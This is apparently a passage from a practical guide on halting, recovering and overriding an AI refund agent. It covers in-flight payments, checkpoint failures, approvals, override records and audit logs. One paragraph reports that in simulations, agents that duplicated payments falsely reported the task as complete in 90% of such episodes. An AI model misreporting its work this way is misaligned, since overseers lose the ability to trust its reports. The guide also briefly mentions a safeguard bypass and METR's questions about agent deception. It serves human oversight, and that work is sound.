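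All this slows the agent down. Xu's full runtime, which also seals its evidence against tampering, handled 3 actions a second on a Windows computer and about 42 on a Linux server. That was roughly one-seventh of the speed without safeguards. The refund batch needs 1.5 payments a second, so even the Windows computer would be fast enough. A version with 60 workers would make 30 payments a second and need the Linux server.

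### The three refunds in flight

When the stop arrives, cases 118, 119 and 120 each have an intent record marked "about to pay", and none has a recorded outcome. The three records look the same, although different things have happened:

| Case | What happened | Gate's log | Provider's answer to a query by key | Entry in the stop record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | The worker never sent the order, because the gate refused it | Refused | No payment | Not paid |
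| 119 | The provider paid, but the worker froze before noting it | Released | A payment of ten times the amount due | Overpaid, with the provider's reference |
| 120 | The worker sent the order and received no reply | Released | No payment | Unknown |

Case 119 is the easiest to settle because the key connects the provider's payment to the intent record, so nobody has to guess whether a payment of the same size belonged to another customer. The entry should give the amount the provider actually paid.

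In case 118, the payment was not sent, because the gate refused it and no payment can leave without permission. The provider's answer alone would not be conclusive. A company without a gate would see an open intent and an empty search result for both 118 and 120, and would have to treat both as unknown. The copy of the worker's memory might then help, if it showed that the worker had not yet opened a connection to the provider.

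Querying the target after a crash can determine an action's outcome, which the key alone cannot do. Xu compared the full runtime with a version that kept its records and keys but never queried the target after a crash. Neither version repeated an action. In 100 cases where the program had crashed just after acting, the full runtime determined every outcome and the version without the query determined none. However, Xu's target was a test database on the same machine that gave prompt and correct answers. Case 120 is harder because the provider's answer may be out of date.

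### When the answer remains unknown

An empty search result for case 120 has three possible explanations (*RetryBench*, 2026): the request may have failed, it may still be waiting, or it may have succeeded but not be visible yet. Checking again helps only if there is a limit to how long the request can wait. Li (2026) proves this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. A program that always finishes the job when the original request has vanished must resend at some point, say after ten minutes. If the original is only delayed by eleven minutes, the program has exactly the same evidence at ten minutes, so it still resends and the customer receives two payments.

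If the provider is known to drop any request it has not carried out within 60 seconds, and its search results lag by at most 120 seconds, then a search that finds no payment three minutes after the request was sent means that the payment has not happened and will not. Li notes that few services publish such limits.

The agent shouldn't settle these cases itself. Li tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes. The strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when an immediate check could reveal the outcome, but in 56% when the request was still on its way. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

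Resending the request with the same key, the usual remedy, would be a mistake for case 120 because the amount is ten times too high. If the original never arrived, resending it would create the overpayment that the stop was meant to prevent. Sending the correct amount under a new key is also risky, because the original might still go through.

Some services let a clerk correct a payment without knowing whether the original went through. In Li's simulation, which follows the behaviour of the payment company Stripe, the service rejects a repeated key if the details have changed. A clerk could send the correct amount under the old key. If the original has already gone through, the service rejects the correction and the clerk learns that the customer was overpaid. Otherwise, the customer receives the right amount, and the service rejects the original if it arrives later. The company should test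 this with its own provider first. The correction is also a new payment, so someone needs to authorise it after the stop.

Until one of these methods works, the entry for case 120 should remain "unknown". Marking it "failed" could lead a clerk to pay it again, and marking it "paid" might leave the customer unpaid. The entry should list the key, the amount, the time of sending, and every query with its time and answer. It should also block other payments for the case and name the person who will check next and the date of that check.

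The 200 cases now consist of 87 correct refunds, 31 known overpayments, 81 customers still waiting and one unknown. The supervisor's screen should continue to show "stopping", with case 120 as the reason. If the provider has no answer by the date in the entry, the person named there has to decide whether to pay the customer. She should record that she decided without knowing the outcome of the first payment.

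## Resuming, undoing or abandoning a stopped run

After stopping the refund run, the company has to recover the overpayments and decide how to finish the remaining cases. It can resume the run from its saved state, restart the remaining work in a new run, or abandon the run and have clerks finish by hand. Before choosing, it needs to find the cause and compare its records with what happened. Someone should authorise a restart only after these checks, and the restart should happen in stages.

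### Finding the cause

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its share orders to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to a technician who installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The new code reused a marker that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Power Peg no longer kept count of completed trades, so it kept trading after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

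Knight's staff looked for the problem while the program was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too, which made the problem worse. The SEC gives no separate figure for the loss this caused. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

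At Knight, the new code kept the old fault from running on seven servers, so undoing the latest change was the wrong fix, though it is often a sensible first guess. Staff had better evidence in the 97 automatic e-mails that Knight's systems had sent them before the market opened. These contained the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Disconnecting the program from the market would have given staff time to read them. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

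The refund supervisor has already stopped the payments, so her engineers have that time. Suppose amounts in the first 87 claims have a decimal point, as in 69.4, and the rest have a decimal comma, as in 69,4. A settings file makes the harness ignore commas, because some shops write a thousand as 1,000, so the agent reads 69,4 as 694. If the company had changed its model that morning, engineers might blame the new model and reinstall the old one, which would make the same mistake. Restoring a checkpoint from before claim 88 would not help either, because the agent would process the same claims with the same setting.

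A good way to test a suspected cause is to try turning the fault on and off. Engineers can run case 88 against a test payment service, changing only the comma setting. The suspected cause should also explain why the other 87 payments were correct, which it does if none of those claims contains a comma.

### Comparing the records with the outside world

Clerks next check the harness's records and the payment provider's list against each other. If a recorded order has no payment, a customer may still be waiting. A payment without a recorded order means that the harness missed an effect and may have missed others.

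They also need to look for changes since the stop, which a checkpoint from before the stop does not contain. A customer may have withdrawn a claim or closed a bank account, or a clerk may have paid someone by hand.

### Five recovery failures

A resumed run can go wrong even if the system restores its checkpoint exactly as saved. Wu and colleagues identify five ways this can happen:

1. Incomplete internal state: the checkpoint omits something the run depends on. For example, it may record that someone has checked the settings file without including the file. If engineers rebuild the machine from an old template, the faulty setting returns, but the restored state still lists it as checked.
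2. Inconsistent parts: the checkpoint combines parts from different moments. A coding agent's conversation may show that its tests passed, while its files date from before the repair that made them pass.
3. Changed external state: the saved information was correct at the time but no longer is. An agent with a restored list of employees may send confidential documents to someone who has left.
4. A different course on replay: the model or a tool gives a different answer the second time. Suppose an agent runs a random selection of tests before releasing a program, finds a defect and crashes before recording it. After recovery, a new selection may miss the defect.
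5. Unrecorded effects: an action took effect after the checkpoint, so restoring the checkpoint removes the run's record of it. The agent may repeat the action, as some frameworks did in Khan's tests, or lose track of its result. For example, it may create a second access key for a cloud service and leave the first one active.

Wu and colleagues measured how often these failures occur using 347 task traces from two benchmarks. Of these, 241 covered work at a computer terminal, such as software engineering and system configuration, and 106 covered operating-system commands, databases and a simulated household. They ran every task on five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions, all with the model DeepSeek-v4.

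The experimenters restored a checkpoint in each run and, where necessary, repeated the later steps three times to see whether the run took a different course. They counted a failure only if it affected something that could change the task's outcome. The table shows how many of each system's 347 runs had each failure.

| System | Incomplete state | Inconsistent parts | Changed external state | Different course on replay | Unrecorded effects |
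|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| All five | 1,166 | 489 | 198 | 1,174 | 40 |

Half of the executions took a different course on replay even with E2B's snapshots of the whole machine, because a more complete checkpoint doesn't make a model give the same answer twice.

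The low rate of unrecorded effects, about 2%, is not very reassuring for a refund agent, because most of the test tasks changed local files or simulated environments, whereas the refund agent makes a payment in every case. Wu and colleagues also found, by checking by hand, that the detection method missed a tenth of these failures, so the true number was probably about 44.

The systems save checkpoints at different times, so the table is not a safety ranking. CrewAI had no failures from changed external state, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its checkpoints coming before the task depended on that state. This result is little evidence of how CrewAI would handle a change that mattered.

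None of the systems Wu and colleagues reviewed had a general way to recheck outside facts when restoring a checkpoint, so the company has to do this itself. It should also confirm that the saved parts come from the same moment, and check with the provider what effects past actions had. Wu and colleagues recommend saving explicit procedures, success conditions and environment details so that a replay stays close to the original run. Limiting how often anyone may restore the same checkpoint also makes sense, since repeated attempts give an agent more chances to pass a random test.

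### Resuming, restarting or handing over

Resuming is most useful after a false alarm or a network failure, when there is no reason to distrust the run's state. It also saves the most work, which matters if an agent has been running for days.

A new run is better if the old conversation or memory may contain the fault. The stopped refund agent's history contains more than 30 wrong amounts, and the model might follow those examples even after engineers correct the setting. Starting again loses almost nothing because each refund is independent of the others.

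The company should abandon automation for this batch if fixing the agent would take longer than doing the work by hand. One clerk needs 6 hours and 40 minutes to pay the 80 customers whose cases have not started. A new run is faster if engineers can correct and test the setting in two hours, but if they need two days, the clerk should pay these customers and the engineers can finish the correction before the next batch.

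Each case must go to either a clerk or the new run, not both, because Khan's gate would not treat a clerk's payment as an earlier attempt at the same refund.

### Undoing finished work

The standard method for undoing a long piece of work comes from databases. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all. Long transactions hold database resources and delay shorter ones. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part already done.

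*What Is Saga Pattern?*, a glossary entry by the software company Tacnode, explains that compensation runs in reverse order. If steps 1, 2 and 3 are complete and step 4 fails, the system compensates for step 3, then step 2, then step 1. The order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. In the refund run, a worker reserves a case before paying it. If the company released the reservation before dealing with the payment, another worker could take the case and pay it again.

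For the overpayments, the company should leave the refund in place and recover only the excess, which is 624.60 euros on a payment of 694 euros that should have been 69.40. Following the method literally would mean taking back the whole 694 euros and then paying 69.40, which would leave the customer without a refund in between. Across all 31 overpayments, the excess is about 19,400 euros if each refund is the same size.

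Compensation can fail if a customer has already spent the money or a recipient has already read an e-mail. It can also fail if other people acted on the wrong payment before the company corrected it. For example, an accountant may have included the payment in a report to the tax authority, which would then need correcting too. Garcia-Molina and Salem's guarantee applies to transactions that a database manages, but the company has no such control over its customers' banks.

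A compensation is also a new effect, so it needs its own intent record and idempotency key. Otherwise, a retry could take the excess from a customer twice. If the customer can't or won't return the money, a named person should decide whether to pursue the debt or write it off.

### What exact checking can prove

An agent system can check whether resuming from a checkpoint would break its own rules. Zheng and colleagues give an algorithm for this, which also covers forking a run into alternatives and merging them again. They call these operations edits. The checker works in four steps:

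1. It lists every way the edited task could finish within the rules.
2. It removes any that could leave a required result impossible to achieve along the way.
3. It repeats the second step until there is nothing more to remove.
4. If any ways to finish remain, it permits exactly those. Otherwise, it rejects the edit and gives a proof that no safe way exists.

The checker has to consider plans together because plans that are safe alone can conflict. Suppose a software team wants to allow both a normal release, with approval before deployment, and an emergency release, with deployment first and a report afterwards. If the agent deploys first, it can no longer complete the normal release within the rules. If the system prevents this by blocking deployment before approval, the emergency release becomes impossible. The checker therefore rejects an edit that has to keep both plans available.

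An edit can also be unsafe because it removes work. If someone restored the refund run with only 79 waiting cases, every remaining payment might follow the rules, but one customer would never receive a refund. The checker lets an edit remove a case only if its refund is complete or the authority that required the refund has signed for the removal.

A verdict applies only to the record the checker examined. If another action changes the record before the edit takes effect, the system must discard the verdict and check again.

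These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The system must register a finite set of possible tool calls in advance, and every call must pass through a trusted component. The agent must be unable to alter the rules or the record. Each change to the record must happen completely or not at all, even if the machine crashes. The checker can't detect a bad rule. If the company's rules allow a refund of 694 euros, the checker will accept that refund for a customer who is owed 69.40 euros.

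Zheng and colleagues verified the core of the method with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved more general results by hand. In their tests, the checker took at most 54 milliseconds to accept edits with 2 to 128 possible results. But when steps may happen in any order, the checker lists each order separately, so the work can grow very quickly. Six independent steps have 720 possible orders, and 80 refunds have far too many to list. The company could check each refund separately, but only if no rule connects them, such as a spending cap for the whole batch.

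### Renewing old approvals

An approval depends on the facts the approver saw. If a supervisor approved a payment of 694 euros because the agent presented that as the amount due, her approval should not carry over to a corrected payment of 69.40 euros. The smaller payment is less risky, but she has not reviewed it. An approval must also be renewed if the recipient or the relevant outside facts have changed, or if the approver relied on a version of the agent that has since proved faulty.

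Asking for approval again is not always safer, because it could allow a second payment if the approved one has already gone through and the restored run has no record of it. In Zheng and colleagues' design, a restored request for the same action uses the existing authorisation instead of creating another. The company should therefore check whether the payment has gone through before asking anyone to approve it again.

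The company needs to renew its original permission to run the batch too. It approved 200 refunds with the old setting, and the new run will pay 80 with a different one.

### Who may authorise a restart

The law gives little guidance on when a stopped system may resume, and none of the forty instruments Perez surveyed covers the question fully. Perez cites the staged return of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as an example of a structured reopening. Anthropic released the model worldwide only after training a classifier to block the method that had been shown to bypass its safeguards.

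The refund supervisor needed only a reasonable suspicion to stop the run. To restart it, someone has to know that the correction works, that the payment records are complete and that the company accepts the remaining risk. The supervisor may know none of these things. The engineer who made the correction knows more about it, but would be judging their own work.

A sensible arrangement is for an engineer to sign for the cause and the correction, and a payments clerk to sign for the comparison with the provider's records. The manager responsible for refunds then authorises the restart. The supervisor should confirm that the explanation fits what she saw, but she shouldn't have to make the decision alone, especially if colleagues are pressing her to clear the backlog. A second engineer should check that the corrected version is on every machine. At Knight, nobody made that check, and the SEC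 found that a simple one could have prevented the losses.

This would be excessive after a false alarm, because people will hesitate to press the button if every stop means a day of collecting signatures. If the payment records are sound and nobody has changed the software, one authorised colleague could release the run after a short check.

The authorisation should name the version, the cases it covers, the limits on the run and the person watching it. It should also state what would stop the run again. Clearing the stop must not restart the payments automatically.

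### Restarting in stages

The engineers first run cases 88 to 120 against the test payment service, since clerks can work out the correct amounts from the claims. They also need to test claims that use other number formats. If the correction makes the harness treat every comma as a decimal mark, it will read 1,000 as 1 and pay a thousandth of what is due.

The 80 real payments could then go out in three stages:

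1. One worker prepares 5 refunds, and the gate holds each until a clerk approves it.
2. One worker pays 15 without individual approval, and a clerk checks them all against the claims before the next stage.
3. Three workers pay the remaining 60, with a limit on single payments.

Using one worker reduces the harm if the correction fails. With the same 22-second delay, one worker could start 11 faulty cases instead of 33. But a small first stage is useful only if it includes the kind of case that failed. The original run would have passed any trial limited to its first 87 cases.

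### What happens to the 200 refunds

| Cases | What the company knows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1–87 | Paid correctly | The payments stand |
| 88–117 | Finished, but with the faulty setting | A clerk checks each payment against its claim, recovers any excess and sends a corrected e-mail |
| 118 | Not paid | A clerk pays it by hand |
| 119 | Overpaid | A clerk recovers the excess and tells the customer |
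| 120 | Outcome unknown | It stays blocked until the provider confirms the outcome or the named person decides |
| 121–200 | Not started | The new run pays them with the corrected version |

The clerk should check cases 88 to 117 individually. The cause suggests that all 30 are wrong in the same way, but asking a customer to return money they were owed would be a second mistake and would harm the customer. The first 87 need only a search for commas in the claims and a comparison with the provider's list.

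The new run can start while case 120 is still unresolved, because its list contains only cases 121 to 200. Tomorrow's batch remains blocked until someone authorises it separately. Its claims may come from other shops, and the trial of these 80 refunds does not show that the agent can read those claims correctly.

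## Overriding a decision and recording the reversal

A clerk now has 30 finished refunds to check, and each correction will override one of the agent's decisions. In the earliest, case 88, the claim reads "24,0", so the company owed the customer 24 euros, but the agent read it as 240 and paid that. A person could have corrected the amount before payment without consequences, but a correction now affects a customer who already has the money.

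### From the first view to the final effect

A person can change a decision before it takes effect only if the system holds it for review. In a purchasing example from *SARC* (2026), a framework that builds governance rules into agent software, orders above a set value wait until a designated person approves, denies or modifies them. If she doesn't decide in time, the system denies the order. This is the framework's working interpretation of human oversight under the AI Act. Orders below the threshold don't wait, so a person can only reverse them afterwards.

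*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between systems whose output people can override and systems that require human judgement before certain actions. Requiring judgement first can prevent an error that an override would only correct afterwards. The refund company chose to let the agent pay by itself, which is reasonable for small sums but means that most overrides will come after the payment.

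The content of an approval request matters as much as its timing. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that human approval needs a policy that determines when to ask, what to show the reviewer and what her approval allows afterwards. Without one, a reviewer with too much context and too little time may approve everything. Too little context is just as bad. If the screen shows only "Refund 240 euros?", she can't find the error in case 88, because 240 euros is a plausible refund. The screen should show the original claim next to the agent's sum.

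She can then change the decision in one of four ways:

| Action | Who may take it | What changes | Whom and what to notify | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard the agent's output | The clerk handling the case | The output stays on file as unused, and the clerk decides from the claim | The dispatcher, so that no worker pays the case as well | None |
| Amend the wording or a detail | The same clerk | A new version replaces the draft, but the decision stands | Anyone who has already received the draft | None |
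| Replace the decision before commitment | A reviewer with authority over the new outcome | The gate drops the old payment order and then accepts a new one | The gate, the worker and the accounts department | Release any money reserved for the old payment |
| Reverse the decision after commitment | A reviewer for corrections, a manager for exceptions | The new decision supersedes the old one, whose payment stays on record | The customer, the accounts department and every program that used the old sum | Recover the difference, pay it or write it off |

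Disregarding an output means deciding as if the agent had produced nothing. That is the right choice for case 118, which the agent never paid, because a clerk who starts from the agent's sum may adjust it instead of calculating the correct amount.

If a reviewer replacing a decision creates the new payment before the gate has dropped the old one, the customer may receive both, because the two payments have different idempotency keys.

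### Who may override which decision

Who has authority to override a decision can depend on how far its effects reach. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies this to air traffic control. Controllers may accept, modify or override the AI's recommendations for their own sectors. Planning controllers coordinate traffic between sectors, and supervisors decide whether the AI system runs at all.

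At the refund company, a reviewer could be allowed to correct any sum to match the claim, because she is applying an existing rule. Letting a customer keep money the company doesn't owe is an exception to the rule, so it makes sense to leave that to a manager. Any limit on a person's authority should apply to the amount that changes hands. Lowering the refund in case 88 to 24 euros takes 216 euros from the customer, so it should count as a 216-euro decision.

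Correcting one refund doesn't give the reviewer authority to change how the agent handles later ones. In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) propose stricter human review before a system stores an analyst's correction in its memory, since a false entry could affect many later decisions. They have not tested the design in production, but the precaution seems sensible.

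### When an approval and its withdrawal cross

Suppose a reviewer approves the corrected payment for case 118 at 15:00:00. Four seconds later she notices that the customer has closed the bank account and withdraws her approval. The withdrawal must stop the payment unless the gate has already released it, for example at 15:00:03.

The gate can establish whether an approval was withdrawn before a release if it handles approvals, withdrawals and releases one at a time and checks the approval's current status just before each release. Comparing the times afterwards is less reliable because the clocks on the reviewer's computer and the gate may differ slightly. The frameworks tested in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* lacked the check just before release.

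The reviewer also needs to know whether the payment was stopped or had already gone out. If the screen said only "Approval withdrawn" after the money had left, she would think the matter closed. It should say either "withdrawn, not paid" or "already paid", and if the money has been paid, the system should open a reversal. The company can make late withdrawals rarer by holding each approved payment for a minute. The customer will hardly notice the delay, and the reviewer will have time to correct a slip.

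A related race occurs when a decision changes after a reviewer opens the case but before she approves it. For example, she opens a case that shows 240 euros, a colleague corrects it to 24, and she clicks "approve" on her outdated screen. Since an approval covers only what the approver saw, the gate should reject her approval and show her the new version.

The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* can help with both races. It is a working draft, version 0.2, written by Shahid, Suttie and Black and released by Brightbeam AI. The draft requires the system to change a task's state and log the change together or not at all. All versions of a decision can share a lasting label, and each can also have its own hash of its contents, so an approval can refer to exactly one version.

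### When two reviewers disagree

Suppose one reviewer corrects case 88 to 24 euros, and a colleague of equal rank thinks the company also owes the customer 7 euros for return postage. If the system accepts whichever decision came last, the two can keep undoing each other's work, and the customer receives contradictory emails. It would be better for the system to treat the colleague's decision as an objection, then hold the case and move no more money until a person with authority over both reviewers decides.

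CHAP offers several voting rules for group decisions. A single approval is enough under one rule, while others require everyone's approval, a minimum number of votes, or a weighted total, with or without a veto. A single approval is a poor rule for payments because it leaves every decision to the most lenient reviewer. Requiring everyone's approval suits actions that nobody can undo, since one refusal blocks them. A majority vote can't settle a split between two people, so a third must be available.

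Reviewers can also contradict each other without knowing it. If a network failure separates two copies of the program that records decisions, each copy may accept a different decision. CHAP can detect this once the copies reconnect, because their entries no longer form a single chain, but people must resolve the conflict. If the decisions authorized payments, both payments may have gone out by then, so a copy that has lost contact with the other should refuse new payment decisions.

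### What an override record must contain

| Field | Why someone will need it |
|---|---|
| Original decision and version | To know exactly what the person changed, and which model and settings produced it |
| Evidence shown | To judge whether the person could have known better |
| Replacement | To carry out the new decision and check that it happened |
| Actor and authority | To establish who decided and whether they were allowed to |
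| Reason | To explain the change to the customer and to colleagues |
| Rule relied on | To treat similar cases alike |
| Time of decision and time of effect | To know which decision was in force at any moment |
| Link to what it supersedes | To follow the case from its beginning |

The system should save the evidence when the reviewer decides, because the file may contain more by the time anyone asks about the decision. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* similarly says that explanations must record the reasoning as it occurred instead of summarising it later. The record can point to the evidence without copying it, as Fatouros and colleagues suggest for sensitive material. The system should also save what authority the reviewer had at the time, since the reviewer may change jobs before an auditor reads the entry.

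CHAP's override event covers most of these fields. It stores a fingerprint of the agent's version, the exact changes, the result, the reviewer's name, her written reason, short tags, the rules she relied on and the time. However, the example entry in the draft has only one time and no field for what the reviewer saw. A company adopting the format would have to add the time the override took effect and the evidence the reviewer saw.

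The optional flag "intent_preserved" records whether a person refined the agent's decision or substituted a different one. It is useful because a refinement and a substitution can look identical in a list of edits.

CHAP does not define the flag exactly. In its example, a reviewer softens the tone of a letter to a customer and adds a sentence saying that she has requested a goodwill credit. The example marks this as a refinement, although the customer now expects money that the agent's draft did not mention. A company should therefore define the flag more strictly and count any change to an amount, a recipient, a promise or a yes-or-no answer as a substitution.

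The earlier entry has to stay in the record even when it was plainly wrong. If the reviewer overwrote 240 with 24, the company's file would show a correct refund while the bank showed a payment of 240 euros. Engineers would lose an example of the decimal fault, and nobody could explain to the customer why she received a request for repayment. The earlier decision was also in force for several hours, and other people may have acted on it in good faith. When CHAP returns a task to an earlier state, it likewise adds a corrective entry instead of deleting anything.

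### Codes, free text and quick overrides

Much of the field evidence on override reasons comes from hospitals, where prescribing software often asks doctors why they are dismissing a warning. The doctor is defending her own order, while the refund reviewer is replacing the system's decision. But both fill in similar forms, and both are tempted to do it carelessly.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug allergy warnings from an Alabama hospital in 2023. Doctors overrode nearly all of them. Three stock reasons accounted for about 87% of the explanations, and the most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Doctors at the hospital said informally that they often picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. In 70% of cases the patient had received the same drug before, which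 may well explain why the doctor overrode the warning, but none of the nine reasons listed in the study mentions this.

Making the reason field mandatory doesn't ensure that people record a useful reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) counted 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals between 2015 and 2017. Doctors had to choose from a menu, but in 38% of cases they chose the option for no reason selected. In another 43% they chose "Physician Approved Override", which only restates that they overrode the alert. They typed an explanation in only 0.3% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

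People may also avoid giving a reason for an override if they have another way to proceed. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied a warning about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. It appeared 1,243 times, and doctors could not continue until they accepted it, gave a reason for overriding it or asked for a reminder at the next visit. They chose the reminder, which needed no justification, 182 times. Samal and colleagues suggest that some may have used it as a workaround, though lack of time or the pandemic could also explain the choice. In four cases a doctor seems to have ordered a drug by mistake, an error that earlier research had linked to warnings that block a person's work.

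Free text is rarer but can be much more informative. Doctors in that study left 98 comments, including "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease) and "Not PCP" (not the patient's primary care physician). The first warning had the wrong facts and the second had reached the wrong person, and no code on the list covered either problem. Some comments were uninformative, such as one that read only "x".

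Even optional comments can be useful. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) analysed doctors' comments on warnings that encouraged them to reduce diabetes medication in older patients. A trial had found that the warnings had no effect on prescribing. Doctors commented on only 764 of 66,634 warnings (about 1%), but in 308 of those comments they disagreed with the guideline behind the warning, and in 203 they described problems with how the warning fitted into their work, such as it going to the wrong doctor. These comments suggest why the trial found no effect, but the doctors who commented may not be typical, so the counts can't show how common each objection was overall.

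The refund company needs a code such as "wrong amount" to count the 30 corrections, and a short text such as "24,0 read as 240" to help find the cause. The list of codes should contain specific reasons, with none selected in advance, and "other" should require a few words. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, an older study of 496 overridden drug warnings, doctors chose "other" 98 times but explained themselves only 18 times.

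For routine corrections, a code is enough. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*, a design for connecting AI to patient records, likewise recommends offering a short reason for disagreement without requiring free text. A written reason should be required when the decision is unusual or has serious consequences. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a clinical trial plan, takes this approach with opioids. Doctors see a request for justification only when they place one of three kinds of risky order for a patient at elevated risk. The plan contains no results, so it remains unclear whether limiting requests in this way produces better reasons.

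Some overrides are too urgent to fill out a form first. Hospital medicine cabinets, for example, have an override that lets nurses take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports that nurses often used the override when nothing was urgent, bypassing a safety check. Possible causes included confusion about when they were allowed to use it, too little training, and queues at the cabinet.

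Blocking a payment, like stopping a run, should take one click, with the reason added within the hour. Releasing a payment that the agent or a rule has blocked should require a reason beforehand, because a mistaken release is harder to undo than a mistaken block.

### When a second person should confirm

In the text published by the European Commission, the AI Act requires a second person's check only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces (Article 14(5)). Once the rule applies, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The duty does not extend to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception because a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal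 at the border.

The rule requires two people to act on a match, but one person can disregard it. The same asymmetry makes sense for other systems. One reviewer should be able to hold a refund, while a very large payment or an unusual exception could require two reviewers to approve it.

The word "separately" also matters. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors. If two reviewers work independently, both will miss 4%. But if one sees the other's answer, agrees with it half the time, and works independently the rest of the time, both will miss 12%. The person confirming should therefore see the claim and work out the sum before seeing her colleague's answer.

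She may also need new evidence. Cardiologists in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* most often said they would turn to further tests if an AI contradicted them, and less often said they would consult a colleague. For a refund, looking up the original order may settle a disagreement faster than getting another opinion.

Whether an override needs confirmation depends on how reliable the system is. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. Their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its advice in 395 of these, and 379 of the resulting diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 33 of their diagnoses were correct. With a system this accurate, a second opinion on every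 rejection could have caught many errors, although the study did not test this. A second opinion would be less useful for the refunds after case 87, because the agent's sums are known to be unreliable and almost every correction will be right.

### The three records of case 88

On Monday afternoon a reviewer called Lind corrects the refund and asks the customer to return 216 euros. The customer replies that she had already phoned the company about the large payment and a staff member had told her the money was hers. On Tuesday the refunds manager, Costa, finds a note of the call and cancels the recovery.

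| Field | Record 88-1 | Record 88-2 | Record 88-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Pay 240 euros | (a) The amount due is 24 euros; (b) recover 216 euros | Cancel the recovery and write off 216 euros |
| Original decision and version | None | 88-1, made with the faulty comma setting | 88-2, part (b) |
| Evidence shown | The claim, "24,0" | The claim and the provider's record of the payment | The same, plus the customer's reply and the note of her call |
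| Actor and authority | Refund agent, under the approval for the batch | Lind, reviewer, who may correct sums to match claims | Costa, refunds manager, who may waive recoveries |
| Reason code | None | Wrong amount | Staff confirmed the payment |
| Reason in words | None | "Agent read 24,0 as 240" | "Customer asked about the amount and our staff told her to keep it" |
| Rule relied on | Refund the sum claimed | Refund the sum claimed; recover overpayments | Honour what staff have confirmed to a customer |
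| Refined or substituted | Not applicable | Substituted | Substituted |
| Time of decision | Monday 10:00:59 | Monday 14:20 | Tuesday 11:15 |
| Time of effect | Monday 10:01:00, payment | Monday 14:25, e-mail requesting repayment | Tuesday 11:20, e-mail withdrawing the request |
| Supersedes | Nothing | 88-1 | 88-2, part (b) only |

Record 88-2 has two parts because Costa disagreed with only one of them. If she had reversed the whole record, the agent's decision would have taken effect again, and the accounts department would have treated 240 euros as the correct refund. With the parts separate, the books show a refund of 24 euros and a loss of 216 euros.

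The evidence field shows that Lind didn't have the note of the phone call in front of her when she decided, so she didn't make a mistake. For the remaining cases, the company should show recent customer contact on the reviewer's screen.

Costa's decision also needs its own compensating step. The customer may have returned the 216 euros on Monday evening, before the second e-mail arrived, so someone has to check and send the money back if necessary.

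The wording of Costa's reason affects other customers. In all 30 finished cases, the agent had sent an automatic e-mail stating the wrong amount. If her reason had said only that the customer "was told the money was theirs", a clerk might have applied it to the other 29 and cancelled every recovery. Costa should decide once whether an automatic e-mail counts as confirmation, and record the decision as a rule before the clerk opens case 89.

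## What the audit log must contain and how to protect it

An investigator who examines the refund run months later will depend on its audit log to learn what ran, what it did, what the supervisor saw, who intervened, when the intervention took effect and what followed. The company should design the log to answer these questions, because it can't later record an event it missed.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wants investigations of serious incidents to also establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether the agent tried to deceive people, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The log of an ordinary run should record which safeguards were active too. If someone had switched off a limit on single payments that morning, the investigator would need to speak to that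 person as well as the supervisor.

### The minimum list of events

| Question | Events to record | Details to include |
|---|---|---|
| What ran? | Start and end of the run; every change to a version, setting, permission or safeguard | Versions of the model, harness and tools; the approval for the run |
| What did it do? | Each decision, each request to act, the gate's answer and the outcome | Case, amount, recipient, idempotency key and the provider's reference |
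| What did the supervisor see? | Each case, warning or approval request that appears on her screen | The exact version on the screen |
| Who intervened? | Each stop, override, approval and withdrawal; each decision to let a run continue after an alarm | Authority and reason |
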